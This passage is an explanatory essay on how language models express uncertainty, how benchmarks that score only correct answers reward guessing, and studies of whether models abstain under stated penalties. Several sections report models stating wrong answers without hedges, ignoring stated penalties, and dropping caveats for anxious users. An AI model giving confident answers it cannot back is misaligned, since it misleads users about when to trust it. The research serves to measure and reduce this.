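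A badly misread hedge can be worse than no hedge. If the right probability of an attack was 65%, a reader who took the hedge to mean 20% would be off by 0.45, which adds 0.20 (0.45²) to the expected Brier penalty. A reader told flatly that an attack was coming would be off by 0.35, which adds only 0.12.

Kent proposed a fixed vocabulary in which "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%. He reserved "possible" for cases where nobody could estimate the odds, and writers were never to modify it with words like "serious". Some colleagues thought this gave language a false precision, and Kent gave up on printing the table in every estimate. US intelligence agencies now have numerical guidelines for such words, but Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities* that people often ignore them.

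Lay readers differ just as widely. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands such words in health information. Across studies, the average reading of "common" ranged from 34% to 71%, and of "rare" from 7% to 21%. European guidelines for drug labels use "rare" for side effects that affect at most 0.1% of people. In 10 of the 12 groups whose preferences researchers measured, most people wanted numbers, alone or with words. That is a reason to question OpenAI's default of avoiding percentages, at least for health questions.

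Language models interpret probability words somewhat differently from people. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions and compared the results with a summary of 20 human studies. Models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them somewhat higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people. Human readings of "possible" also split into two groups, one near zero and one near 50%, so no single number would suit both.

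A model may use a word at the wrong time even when people agree on what the word means. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human readings of 115 expressions, then prompted models to use such expressions in their answers. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, the values people gave these expressions helped separate right answers from wrong ones. But when GPT-4o answered grade-school maths problems, those values did worse than chance. The researchers then fitted a new value to each expression, based on how often the model's answers were right when it used that expression. This beat other methods that need only one response per question, and did about as well as methods that need several. A developer could use the fitted values to rewrite a reply whose "very likely" means "perhaps", but a user doesn't have those values and has to read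 the word in its ordinary sense.

Another measure, described in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), compares how decisive a reply sounds with how consistent the model's answers are when it is asked the same question repeatedly. The paper calls a reply faithful if the two match. The score is 1 minus the average gap between them, with every level of consistency given equal weight, so a model that never hedged would get about 0.5. Leading models typically get 0.5 to 0.7. A model with a perfect score can still give false answers, because it can be consistently wrong.

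### Accuracy against informativeness

A less specific answer is more likely to be true but tells the user less. An assistant designed only to be right would therefore give answers with no content. *Guessing as Compression* gives the example "Some country will win the world cup", which is almost certainly true but useless. In three studies reported in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) had people rank estimates of uncertain quantities. The rankings fitted a model in which accuracy and informativeness each add to an estimate's value, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Yaniv and Foster's example of an estimate that gives up too much informativeness for accuracy is a forecast that inflation will be "0% to 80%".

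*Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) gives the example of a witness who can't say that an accident happened at 5:17 but can say that it was between 5:00 and 5:30. In the paper's first experiment, 40 students answered 40 factual questions twice, once with a narrow range and once with a range about five times as wide. For the fall of the Berlin Wall, for example, they gave a 2-year range and a 10-year range. They then chose which answer they would give as an expert witness before a government committee.

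| | Share correct |
|---|---|
| All narrow answers | 32% |
| All wide answers | 75% |
| The answers students chose to give | 59% |

Students chose the narrow answer 41% of the time, and mostly chose well. The narrow answers they gave were right 50% of the time, but on the questions where they gave the wide answer, their narrow answers would have been right only 21% of the time. A simple rule predicted about 90% of choices across the experiments. Under this rule, students give the narrow answer if their confidence in it is above some level, and the wide one otherwise. That level fell in a later experiment that offered a larger reward for precision.

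The students' confidence was less reliable than their choices suggest. In a second experiment, their confidence in narrow answers averaged 45%, but only 28% of those answers were right. For wide answers the figures were closer, at 71% and 65%. Someone who overrates precise answers will give too many of them. An assistant with the same bias would need to calibrate its confidence separately for each level of detail.

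People also resist giving answers that sound absurdly vague. When Yaniv and Foster (1997) asked for ranges wide enough to be right 95% of the time, people were right only 47% of the time, and their ranges would have had to be 17 times as wide to meet the target. Overconfidence could explain some of this, but Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, argue that people also avoid answers so uninformative that they seem ridiculous. They let 24 students choose ranges of any width, with the aim of helping a friend. The students could have widened their ranges on hard questions to keep the same chance of being right, but they were right on only 37% of these, compared with 63% of easier ones. When no answer is both informative enough and likely enough to be right, the sensible reply is "I don't know". People who can't say that tend to give an answer they don't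 believe in, and an assistant that must always sound useful is in the same position.

Philosophers have tried to write the trade-off as a formula. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, imagine a student who will choose between four law schools, with a 38% chance of Yale, 30% of Harvard, 20% of Stanford and 12% of NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess, and so is "Yale or Harvard". "Yale or Stanford" is odd, because it skips a more probable option. They propose that a guess is worth

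probability of being true × J^(share of the options it rules out)

where J is at least 1 and is higher the more the guesser values detail. If J is above about 10, "Yale" is the best guess. Between about 3 and 10 it is "Yale or Harvard", and near 1 it is all four schools. No value of J makes "Yale or Stanford" best, because "Yale or Harvard" rules out just as many options and is more probable.

An earlier formula, published by the philosopher Isaac Levi in 1967, subtracts a penalty for every option a guess leaves open. With four options, the penalty is a quarter of a "boldness" setting between 0 and 1, and the guesser should include any school whose probability exceeds the penalty. Even at the boldest setting, the cutoff is 25%, which gives "Yale or Harvard". So Levi's rule never recommends "Yale" alone in this case, although most people would find that guess reasonable. The right formula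 is still in dispute. Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, argues that Dorst and Mandelkern's version breaks some plausible rules for good guesses, and Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, propose an account that doesn't use this kind of utility theory.

Dorst and Mandelkern's formula gives a false guess a value of zero, so any guess with some chance of being true beats silence. That may suit a conversation about a friend's plans, but it is a limitation for an assistant, because a user who acts on a false answer can end up worse off than before.

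### Pricing a birth year

With a penalty for errors, the same rule covers both whether to answer and how specific to be. Suppose a user asks what year a lesser-known painter was born. The assistant is 35% confident in its best guess at the year, 80% confident in the decade and 99% confident in the century. A correct year is worth 1 to the user, a correct decade 0.5 and a correct century 0.1. A wrong answer at any level carries a penalty of L, and silence is worth 0. An answer that has probability p of being right, and is worth V if it is, has an expected value of pV − (1 − p)L.

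| Answer | Confidence | Value if right | Payoff, L = 1 | Payoff, L = 9 | Full credit for any true answer, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 35% | 1 | −0.30 | −5.50 | −0.30 |
| Decade | 80% | 0.5 | +0.20 | −1.40 | +0.60 |
| Century | 99% | 0.1 | +0.089 | +0.009 | +0.98 |

With a penalty of 1, the assistant should name the decade. Above about 1.6, it should name the century instead. At 9, only the century has a positive payoff, and it is barely above zero. Above 9.9, the assistant should say nothing.

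A vaguer answer scores less when it is right, so the assistant needs more confidence to give it. The threshold is L/(V + L), where V is the score for a right answer and L is the penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50% for the year, 67% for the decade and 91% for the century. With a penalty of 9, the century's threshold is 98.9%, so an assistant that is 99% confident but right only 98% of the time should abstain rather than name the century.

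The last column shows the scores if a grader gives full credit to any true statement. Naming the century now scores 0.98 and naming the decade 0.60, though the decade is far more useful to the user. "Some time in the last thousand years" would score even higher, since widening an answer can never make it less probable. Training an assistant with this grader would therefore teach it to give vague answers.

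The example simplifies by giving every error the same penalty. A birth year that is off by one may do no harm, but a wrong century could send a researcher to the wrong archive.

### Scoring answers at several levels of detail

To reward useful detail, a grader has to decide how much credit to give each level of detail. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) lists correct answers to each question from most to least specific. It counts a reply as accurate if it matches any of them, and separately scores how informative it is. The informativeness score falls with each step down the list, by a constant factor that the grader chooses.

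Ellinger and Groh instead calculate the values from how far an answer narrows the possibilities. For dates, they start from a span of 1,000 years and measure each answer's gain on a logarithmic scale, so every tenfold narrowing counts equally. If the question asks only for a year, the century is worth a third as much as the year, and the decade two-thirds as much. The choice of scale can change which answer is best, as the painter example shows with the penalty still at 1.

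| How value falls with detail | Values for year, decade, century | Payoff for decade | Payoff for century |
|---|---|---|---|
| The values used above | 1, 0.5, 0.1 | +0.20 | +0.09 |
| Halves at each step | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | +0.20 | +0.24 |
| Logarithmic | 1, 0.67, 0.33 | +0.33 | +0.32 |

With the same confidence and the same penalty, the century scores best on one scale and the decade on the other two. None of the scales depends on what the user wants the date for. Someone choosing between two exhibitions on different centuries needs only the century, even if it narrows the date only slightly.

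Ellinger and Groh tested four models on when and where well-known people were born and died, with a penalty of 1 for an error and 0 for no answer. They also trained a version of each model to choose its own level of detail. To build the training examples, they sampled 20 answers to each question and kept the most specific value that at least 16 of them shared. If the answers had too little in common, the model learned to say "I don't know". For comparison, they reduced the original model's answers to one fixed level of detail, chosen afterwards to give the best score. The table shows the results for dates with two of the smaller models.

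| Model and method | Accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B, original answers | 14% | −0.74 |
| Same answers, cut to the century | 87% | +0.03 |
| Trained to choose the level | 56% | +0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B, original answers | 38% | −0.24 |
| Same answers, cut to the year | 75% | +0.15 |
| Trained to choose the level | 70% | +0.30 |

The century answers score barely better than silence, and no better than the trained model's answers, which were wrong more often but more detailed when right. Accuracy alone would make the century answers look far more successful. Overly precise answers can also hide much of a model's knowledge. Cutting Ministral's dates to the year nearly doubled its accuracy without further training.

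Training didn't help every model. On both dates and places, the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, scored better with a fixed cut than with training. When the researchers tried other kinds of question, they ranked a right answer above silence and silence above a wrong answer. By that ranking, Gemma's original responses won more often than the trained ones. In 916 of the 1,103 cases where the original won, it had abstained and the trained version had given a wrong answer. Training an assistant to look for a safer level of detail may lead it to answer even when no level is safe.

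Dates and places have natural levels of specificity, but answers to most questions don't. *Granuscore* (2026) estimates how specific any text is without a list of levels. Ellinger and Groh found that its scores agreed only fairly well with human judgments, and better when they also took word count into account. Two people comparing the same pairs of answers agreed only 68% of the time, so part of the difficulty is in the concept of specificity itself.

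### Informative and empty hedges

A hedge is informative if it is more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Suppose the travel assistant answers 100 refund questions and gets 20 wrong. If it says "probably" in 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones, a customer who hears "probably" faces a 60% chance of error, and one who doesn't faces a 10% chance. If it says "probably" in all 100, customers who would otherwise have assumed certainty may still take the word as a warning, but they can't use it to decide which answers to check.

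An empty hedge such as "It depends on many factors" contains no answer, so it can't pass or fail this test. "It depends on whether your fare is Flex or Basic" does tell the customer what to look for.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how informative models' unprompted hedges are. They tested five models whose weights anyone can download: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Each model answered 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one that didn't identify the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The prompt told the models to be accurate and concise, and didn't mention confidence. Two of the researchers marked the replies for correctness and wording.

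Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 to 83% for Nemotron. The models hedged more often when they were wrong, in 24.7% of wrong answers compared with 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. The wording separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

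Whether such a hedge helps depends on how confident the user needs to be before acting on an answer. Unhedged answers from these models were right about 60% of the time, and hedged ones 36%. A user who needs 70% confidence should act on neither, and one who needs only 30% should act on both, so the hedge changes nothing for either. It does help a user who needs 50%, for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. Judging by the published rates, acting on every answer would gain this user about 11 points per 100 answers, and ignoring the hedged ones would raise that to about 16.

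When questions were incomplete, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer 34% of the time. When they answered anyway, their error rate was 52%, compared with 39% on complete questions. Their wording gave little sign of the extra risk. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

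The most useful hedge would often have been to state the assumption behind the answer. "If you mean Geronimo, he was Apache" gives users an answer they can easily check, because they know which chief they meant. "He was probably Apache" leaves unclear what the doubt is about.

The 75.3% figure probably overstates how often the models gave no sign of doubt. The researchers counted "I think" and "might" as hedges, but put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements. Nearly all the unhedged errors were in that category, and only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The two raters also agreed only moderately on how to classify the wording until they reread the definitions and marked it again. Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models never saw, which inflated the error rates. The researchers tested no proprietary models and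 ran the reasoning models at their lowest setting, so stronger systems may hedge more informatively.

Hedges are also less useful when they depend on something other than the chance of error. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If a model drops its caveats because a user is worried, their absence is weaker evidence that the answer is reliable, at a time when a mistake could matter most.

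## How benchmark scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, count only right answers. An answer of "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong date. Kalai and colleagues (preprint, September 2025; *Nature*, April 2026) argue that this is a major reason why hallucinations persist. They argue that early training leaves models prone to errors about obscure facts, and that grading then gives developers little reason to make models admit ignorance instead.

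### The errors that pretraining leaves behind

Models learn spelling well because its patterns recur throughout the text used in pretraining, the stage of training in which they learn to predict the next word. But a model can't work out a birthday it has never seen, because birthdays follow no pattern.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens by counting facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 birthday statements in the data are about people whose birthday appears only once. By a method from Alan Turing, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays are not in the data. The model has learned to answer birthday questions with a date, so it gives one for these people too, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. It should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about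 national capitals, because the training data mentions each one many times.

This holds even if the training text is free of errors and includes many people saying "I don't know". A model learns from it how often people decline to answer a question, but not when it lacks the answer itself. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the result, without prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

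The general proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Take a set of statements that is half valid and half random errors, and let the model accept those to which it assigns a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

share of errors when writing ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged − small terms

When a birthday is missing from the training data, the model can do no better than chance at judging whether a statement of the date is correct. It misjudges half of these statements, so nearly all the dates it writes will be wrong.

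One of the terms is small only if the model is calibrated, in the sense that it produces high-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text. Pretraining encourages this, but later training can change it, so the proof doesn't make hallucination inevitable. The preprint from OpenAI describes a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". Such a system would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very poorly.

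### Why abstaining never wins under right-or-wrong grading

Suppose a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". The expected score for an answer is then its probability of being right, and the expected score for abstaining is zero. At least one of the plausible answers is right, so their probabilities add up to at least 1, and at least one is above zero. However unsure the model is, its best guess therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

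For a birthday, the best guess has at least a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Web search doesn't change the argument, because when the search fails, a guess still has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. The proof assumes that the grader will accept some specific answer. If a question rests on a false premise and every specific answer is marked wrong, guessing only ties with abstaining. A few tests treat "can't tell" as the right answer. One of them, BBQ, includes a question about which of two people seen fleeing a bombing was probably responsible, when nothing in the question points to either.

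Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations from four popular leaderboards and found that such credit is rare.

| How it grades | Evaluations | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BIG-Bench Hard | None |
| Comparison with a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level), Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Automatic checks | SWE-bench (programming), IFEval (following instructions) | None |
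| Rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | WildBench (real user chats) | Some |

WildBench may favour bluffing, because its scoring guide gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy, but a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

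Ten evaluations are a small sample, and the review dates from June 2025. But developers cared about these tests at the time. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included results for several of them, and OpenAI has published results for most of the same ones.

OpenAI compared o4-mini with a newer, more cautious model on SimpleQA, but the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of caution. Kalai and colleagues ran o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on the same test, first with the questions alone and then with a note telling the model to always guess because only right answers earn credit.

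| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When neither model is told to guess, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but only because GPT-5-mini declines to answer questions it could have guessed at. (OpenAI's own figures differ somewhat but give the same ranking.) When told to guess, GPT-5-mini gave about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Those guesses would be worth making only if a wrong answer did less than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer did good, so for most purposes GPT-5-mini was right to withhold them.

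### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, where each test question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. A question might end with a note that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0. Alternatively, the note could give 75% credit for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. Both rubrics reward the same behaviour, because answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

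| | Right | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0.75 for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Subtract 0.75 from each score | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Divide each score by 0.25 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

In general, subtracting the reward t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns the score for a wrong answer into −t/(1 − t). This equals −L when t = L/(1 + L), the answer threshold that follows from Chow's rule. Rescaling changes the size of score differences, but not which reply has the best expected score or how models rank by average score. With t at 0.75, a gap of 0.04 on the penalty scale is 0.01 on the reward scale. The preprint misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.

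When a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, a model can't adjust how readily it answers to suit that penalty. A model that guesses freely will then do best on tests with a low penalty, and one that answers only when its confidence is high will do best on tests with a high penalty. Stating the penalty lets one model do well on both.

A single fixed penalty would also suit some questions badly. Anthropic has used a "net score" that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which makes any guess above 50% confidence worthwhile. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) write that a wrong birthday may do no harm in casual conversation but could be serious if a hospital needs the date to verify a patient's treatment.

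Kalai and colleagues want to add open rubrics to the main benchmarks instead of creating more hallucination tests, which rarely appear on leaderboards. A model that gains a little on one hallucination test but loses accuracy on nine other benchmarks looks worse overall.

Many human exams penalize wrong answers or have done so. The preprint lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC mathematics contests and, "in earlier years", the American SAT, AP and GRE. Such penalties can be mild. On a question with five options, losing a quarter of a point for an error makes a blind guess worth 1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0 on average. The confidence threshold for answering is then only 20%, so a student who can rule out one option should guess. An open rubric with a threshold of 75% or 90% requires much more certainty.

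The SAT used to penalize wrong answers but no longer does. One drawback of such a penalty is that scores depend on boldness as well as knowledge, so a timid student can score lower than a bolder one who knows no more. That is a problem for an exam meant to measure only knowledge, but it matters less for a test of an AI assistant, since judging when to answer is part of the assistant's job.

### Testing a hallucination check with and without open rubrics

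Kalai and colleagues used their two-answer check, in which a model abstains if its two answers to a question disagree, to see how scoring affects a developer's choices. In February 2026, they ran it on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models. Each table cell gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| | Plain question, L = 0 | Plain question, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
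|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, and a developer who looked only at that column would reject the check for all four models. But under an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

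The second column complicates the case for open rubrics. The models there were not told that errors would lose points, and the check still raised all four scores, so a hidden penalty would also have encouraged developers to adopt the check. An open rubric also gives the model a chance to adapt. Without the check, Grok 4's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question stated the rules, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18.

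Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so for the third column the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The gains of one or two points there come from having a second answer to choose from, so they don't show that making a model abstain after a check can leave its accuracy intact.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the questions stated the rules. Each would have done better by never answering. A score below zero means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models therefore answered many questions on which they should have abstained. Later experiments tested more closely whether models follow a stated threshold.

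High penalties also magnify grading mistakes. The answers were graded by another language model, GPT-4.1. If such a grader wrongly rejected 10 of every 100 right answers, a model that got everything right would score 90 − 10 × 9 = 0 at the highest penalty, L = 9. The results at L = 3 are less sensitive to these mistakes, because the same model would still score 90 − 10 × 3 = 60 out of 100.

The experiment wasn't designed to rank the four models, which ran at default settings with no adjustment for cost. The check also takes a lot of computation, because it needs two answers and a comparison for each question.

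### How AA-Omniscience scores errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a prominent benchmark that penalizes errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its first version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without web search or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The main score is

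100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, so answering has a better expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 50%. The prompt's word "confident" is less exact than an open rubric because it could reasonably mean 50% or 95%.

Abstentions and partly correct answers both score zero. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is right and "28.0" is wrong, while "25" counts as partly correct and so scores zero.

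The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. A user who wants to know how often the model's answers are wrong needs selective risk instead. Two invented models show the difference.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Main score | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
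|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, often guesses when unsure | 80 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 50% | 11% |
| Knows little, usually abstains | 10 | 20 | 70 | −10 | 22% | 67% |

The second model has the lower hallucination rate, but two-thirds of the answers it gives are wrong.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8 points and 36% accuracy. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. By these figures, it got about 49% of all questions wrong, for a score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku was much less accurate, at 16%, but with a hallucination rate of 26% it would score higher, at about −6. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answered would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Even the most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions.

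Scores have risen quickly since then. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points. By late April 2026 the top score was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy that month, at 57% in Artificial Analysis's standings, but only the third-highest main score, at 20. Those two figures imply that it got about 37% of the questions wrong.

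Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads, with a score of 67 and accuracy of 79% at its highest setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. This version of the benchmark, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. That lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 33 to 67 probably understates the improvement. Models scored almost the same on public and private questions, so the results don't seem to come from memorizing published answers.

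Claude Fable 5.2's two figures imply that it got about 12% of all questions wrong. That is about 13% of its right and wrong answers combined, but its hallucination rate would be about 57%, because that rate counts only the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, its score would be about 79 − 36 = 43. With a penalty of 9, it would be about 79 − 108 = −29, which is worse than never answering, though a model told of that penalty might abstain more.

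Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A small model can find it easier to recognize what it doesn't know. In OpenAI's example of a question in Māori, a model that knows no Māori can say so, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. It is therefore a poor idea to choose a model for its low hallucination rate without also checking how many questions it gets right.

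AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis' main general ranking, the Intelligence Index, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of the index added AA-Omniscience and dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the ten evaluations that Kalai and colleagues criticized. At least one major leaderboard has therefore moved in the direction they wanted, though it uses a single fixed penalty for wrong answers.

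### Objections to the argument and the remedy

The proof shows that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, but it doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from developers chasing accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its tendency to abstain lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA, so developers don't always put the leaderboard first. Three of the paper's four authors worked on it at OpenAI, which can reward abstention in its own training regardless of how outside leaderboards score it. Testing the causal claim would require changing the scoring and seeing whether developers then built different models. The rise in AA-Omniscience scores is consistent with the claim, but models' factual knowledge has also grown a lot over the past year.

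Kalai and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A customer asking about a refund won't mention that a wrong answer loses three points. A model could learn to follow stated penalties perfectly and still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question. Tests that hide the penalty but vary it with the context could measure that judgment. Someone would have to decide how much worse it is to be wrong about a lift's weight limit than about an acronym, and developers would probably dispute the numbers. Open rubrics avoid that dispute because even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the prompt states it.

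The preprint also acknowledges that the categories right, wrong and abstained leave out hedges. If a grader marks "probably 1879" the same as "1879", the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. If the grader counts every hedge as an abstention, the model loses credit for a useful answer. The preprint calls the three categories "a false trichotomy", but prefers them to grading that has no place for "I don't know". Open rubrics can therefore reward a model for abstaining at the right times, but not for telling the user which of its answers to double-check.

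## Whether models respond to stated penalties

Open rubrics can help only if a model changes which questions it answers when the stated penalty changes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, lists three requirements for this: the model must have the option to abstain, it must compare the threshold with its probability of being correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability and act on it.

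A high abstention rate can't show that a model meets all three. If a model abstains on 90 of 100 questions at a 75% threshold, it may have been less than 75% confident on those 90, or it may have abstained because the prompt mentioned abstaining. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing only the threshold in the prompt.

### Penalties from 1 to 100

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested how 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, respond to stated penalties. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school maths), MedQA (medical licensing exams) and GPQA. Every prompt offered "I don't know" as a reply. All but a control version also stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for a wrong answer and told the model to maximize its expected reward. The confidence needed to justify answering rises from 50% at the smallest penalty to 99% at the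 largest.

On GSM8K, models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. On MedQA, no model abstained in about 70,000 replies, though 6% to 36% of answers were wrong. With an error rate of 6% and a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question scores 94 − 6 × 100 = −506 per 100 questions, while one that never answers scores 0.

The GSM8K result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because a model that gets 96% of such problems right may be more than 99% sure of most of its answers and so should abstain on only a few. GPQA is a better test because the models got only 24% to 74% of its questions right, and some of them did abstain more often when the penalty was high. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions with no stated penalty and 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat went from 1.6% to 10.9%. But GPT-4o still answered 79% of the questions at the higher penalty,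 when only near-certainty would have justified an answer.

In one reply to a salary problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 noted that the question was ambiguous, weighed the possible loss, and drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply. It then gave a figure anyway, which the grader marked wrong.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a test called RiskEval, which sets penalties of up to 100 for wrong answers. They asked ten models to answer questions and state their confidence. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence and how often they abstained changed little. Confidence should stay steady, because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right, but the models' decisions about whether to answer should have changed.

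The researchers then set aside the models' own decisions and applied the threshold L/(1 + L) to their stated confidence. The table shows average scores for four of the models at penalties of 10 or more, divided by 1 + L so that the largest penalties don't dominate. A model that never answers scores 0.

| | Humanity's Last Exam: own decisions | Threshold applied afterwards | GPQA: own decisions | Threshold applied afterwards |
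|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 | −0.06 | +0.01 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.54 | −0.09 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.69 | −0.004 | −0.27 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | −0.79 | −0.37 | −0.26 | −0.03 |

Applying the threshold afterwards raised all ten models' scores on both tests, but none reached zero on Humanity's Last Exam. Stated confidence was unreliable there. Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 89%, with a calibration error of 50 points. On the much easier GSM8K, the same procedure slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score, because its stated confidence averaged only 81% although it answered nearly every question correctly.

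The prompt may have discouraged abstention by asking for the model's "best answer". But in a second version, Wang and colleagues also told the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, and the results were almost identical.

### Estimating first, then deciding

A model could fail these tests because it can't weigh a gain against a loss, or because it doesn't do so while answering a question. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) distinguished between these explanations using six models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families. In the most extreme case, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. The models abstained on only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions with these payoffs, but declined 93% to 99% of the time when the same payoffs were presented as a pure gamble with four options. Poor confidence estimates can't explain the gap, because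 abstaining is the best choice at any confidence below 100%.

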